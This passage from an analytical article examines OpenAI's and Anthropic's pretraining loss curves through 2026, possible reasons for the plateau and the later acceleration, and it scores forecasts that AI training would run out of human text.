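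The size of the break is less certain than its existence. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news report with a human reviewer, the loss has been falling about four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as before, depending on how the trend is fitted. The faster trend also covers only nine months.

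Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, worries that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The loss is an average per token, so if the new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens for the same code, an equally good model would have a loss about 5% higher, for example 1.00 instead of 0.95, because each token would cover slightly more text. That would hide a real improvement of 0.05, more than two years' worth at the pace before 2026. Correcting for it would make the earlier decline steeper and reduce the factor of seven to about four. The fall in 2026 would remain, because it came long after the change.

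Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges its test set is small.

### Why the loss was flat until 2026

GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later. A shortage of text, which several people announced during those years, could produce a plateau like this. Two other pieces of evidence count against that explanation.

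GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 in 2026. OpenAI could therefore lower its loss in the middle of the plateau by using more compute. Anthropic had the same public web to draw on, and its loss kept falling before 2026, according to Techkoll's report on METR's comparison.

A more likely explanation is that OpenAI put its effort elsewhere. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that reinforcement learning had most of the field's attention while pretraining remained important but "boring". Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning.

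If companies moved compute as well as attention to reinforcement learning, they also needed less text. With compute-optimal training, a company that moves half of its budget needs 29% less text, which delays full use by about five months at the forecast's growth rate. Moving 90% of the budget cuts the need by 68% and delays full use by about 16 months. That could explain the whole gap between the disclosed datasets and the trend.

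However, pretraining still took most of the compute for the K2-Horizon models. Reinforcement learning also increases the demand for text in one respect, since Patel and Han point out that developers overtrain models partly to make this stage cheaper.

OpenAI may also have tried and failed to scale up its pretraining. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that the company had failed to do so for two years before the break. If so, technical problems reduced its demand for text.

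### Where the improvement in 2026 came from

gw thinks the acceleration is mostly OpenAI catching up. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. About five or six months separate Spud from the training behind GPT-6.2, enough time for one of the largest runs, which outsiders estimate take three to four months. OpenAI could have fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated research, and then used chips that it had not been able to exploit before. gw presents this as the explanation to beat, not as established, and criticizes METR's analysis for leaving it out.

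Better algorithms could have contributed too. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a post by a small AI company, reports matching DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model with about 50 times less compute. The comparison uses bits per byte, a form of loss that does not depend on the tokenizer. Both models scored 0.202 on private code. Magic's model was slightly worse on research papers held out of its training (0.407 against 0.404) and better on mathematical reasoning (0.647 against 0.678).

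Magic attributes the reduction in compute to algorithms, which implies a reduction in data as well. A fiftieth of DeepSeek's compute is about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Even at 1,000 tokens per parameter, a run of that size would use only about 6 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of DeepSeek's 33 trillion. If the leading companies have made similar progress, they need much less text to reach a given loss than the 2024 forecast assumed, though they may instead train better models on just as much text.

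More text alone is unlikely to explain why OpenAI's loss fell by roughly 0.12 between February and November 2026. Under the Chinchilla formula, going from 33 trillion to 340 trillion tokens would lower loss by only about 0.03. The comparison is loose because the formula describes web text and OpenAI measured loss on code, but code would have to follow a very different law for quantity to explain most of the fall.

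A change in the data mixture is harder to rule out. Training on more code makes a model better at predicting code, and Raschka says companies still need to work out how much code to include in the mixture. OpenAI could have lowered its loss on this test by adding human-written programs, generating new ones, or repeating the ones it had. The loss would look the same in each case, so the record shows that pretraining improved but not whether human text was scarce.

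### Anthropic's curve and the capability indexes

In December Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response. Techkoll reports that, by METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic had no comparable plateau beforehand. The companies used different test sets, so their losses aren't directly comparable. Still, Anthropic's loss, like OpenAI's, fell in the period when a shortage of text should have begun to show.

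By contrast, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that three of four broader measures of ability began improving faster around the time when companies introduced reasoning models, used more reinforcement learning and let models generate more text before answering. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed no such change. In that test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has concentrated on other kinds of task, which may be why.

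The speed-up therefore came while OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat. In 2026 the loss began to fall quickly, but neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a matching change in trend. Three METR researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich, suggested in a research note on 5 December that capability also depends on how well models use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning. This ability can raise test scores even when the loss hardly changes, and OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much of their capability comes from it and how much from lower loss. The explanation is a hypothesis, and METR describes such notes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

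Kaplan says large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved the capability scores of Anthropic's models but left their loss almost unchanged. A shortage of pretraining text could therefore slow the fall in loss for some time before it slowed AI as a whole. So far, neither the fall in loss nor the rise in capability scores has slowed. Patel and Han warn that the main source of progress in pretraining would stall if synthetic data turned out to have limited value, but they say they have no active reason to think it does.

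### The scores

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a research conference in December 2024 that the field had reached "peak data" and that pretraining as researchers knew it would end. Elon Musk said in January 2025 that AI training had already exhausted human data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall progress. In November 2026 the panel of AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, judged that scaling is hitting limits.

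The table gives scores for both these statements and the dated forecasts. A score marked "Disclosed" is based on published dataset sizes and could change if the leading companies revealed theirs.

| Forecast or statement | One run uses all the usable text | More human text stops helping | Lack of data slows progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| nostalgebraist (2022): too little good text beyond about 2.2 trillion tokens | Wrong | No forecast | No forecast |
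| Epoch AI (2022): high-quality text before 2026 | Wrong | No forecast | 20% chance by 2040; no sign yet |
| Epoch AI (2022): low-quality text, 2030 to 2050 | Too early to score | No forecast | As above |
| Epoch AI (2024): 2028, range 2026 to 2032 | Open; behind schedule (disclosed) | No forecast | Expected only after full use, if nothing replaces text |
| Epoch AI (2024), scenario of 100-fold overtraining: 2025 | Not reached (disclosed) | No forecast | No forecast |
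| Epoch AI's follow-up (2024): about 2029 | Too early to score | No forecast | Other data could fill the gap; no slowdown yet |
| Epoch AI (2025): plausibly before 2027 | Not reached (disclosed) | No forecast | None before 2030; right so far |
| Sutskever (2024) | Not reached (disclosed) | No support | Wrong so far |
| Musk (2025) | Wrong (disclosed) | No support | No forecast |
| Amodei | No forecast | No forecast | 10% chance; no stall so far |
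| AI100 panel (2026) | No forecast | No forecast | No support in the loss data |

The 2022 forecast that high-quality text would run out failed because it underestimated the usable supply. It put the stock at 11 trillion tokens, and Meta passed that with Llama 3 in April 2024, close to the predicted date. Demand had grown faster than expected. On the forecast's historical trend, the largest dataset would have reached about 5.5 trillion tokens by then, little more than a third of what Meta used. But Meta could train on web text that the estimate had excluded, so the supply did not run out.

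In its 2025 update, Epoch AI moved its projected date for running out of training data from 2028 to possibly before 2027, after the largest disclosed datasets had more than doubled in a year. The disclosed totals have not grown since. With less than a month left before 2027, the earlier date could be right only if a leading company has used several times as much text as anyone has reported.

Musk's claim is hard to reconcile with what developers did afterwards. For a model it released in 2026, Microsoft found 30 trillion tokens of human-generated training data, twice the size of Llama 3's training set, although some of the data may be repeated. Musk would have been more accurate if he had meant that companies had already collected most of the good text that was easy to get.

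The predictions in Sutskever's talk have a more mixed record than the table can show. He expected developers to turn to synthetic data, agents and models that reason for longer, and they did. Nearly half of the K2-Horizon corpus is synthetic, and most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining. But he linked this shift to the end of pretraining as the field knew it, and OpenAI's pretraining then improved faster than before.

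Amodei's estimate of a 10% chance has no deadline and is compatible with either outcome, but the absence of a stall so far favours him over those who thought one likely. The AI100 panel's view covers more than data, and limits of money, energy or reliability might still support it. For pretraining, though, the panel published its view in the same month as evidence that the loss of OpenAI's models was falling faster than at any time since GPT-3.5.
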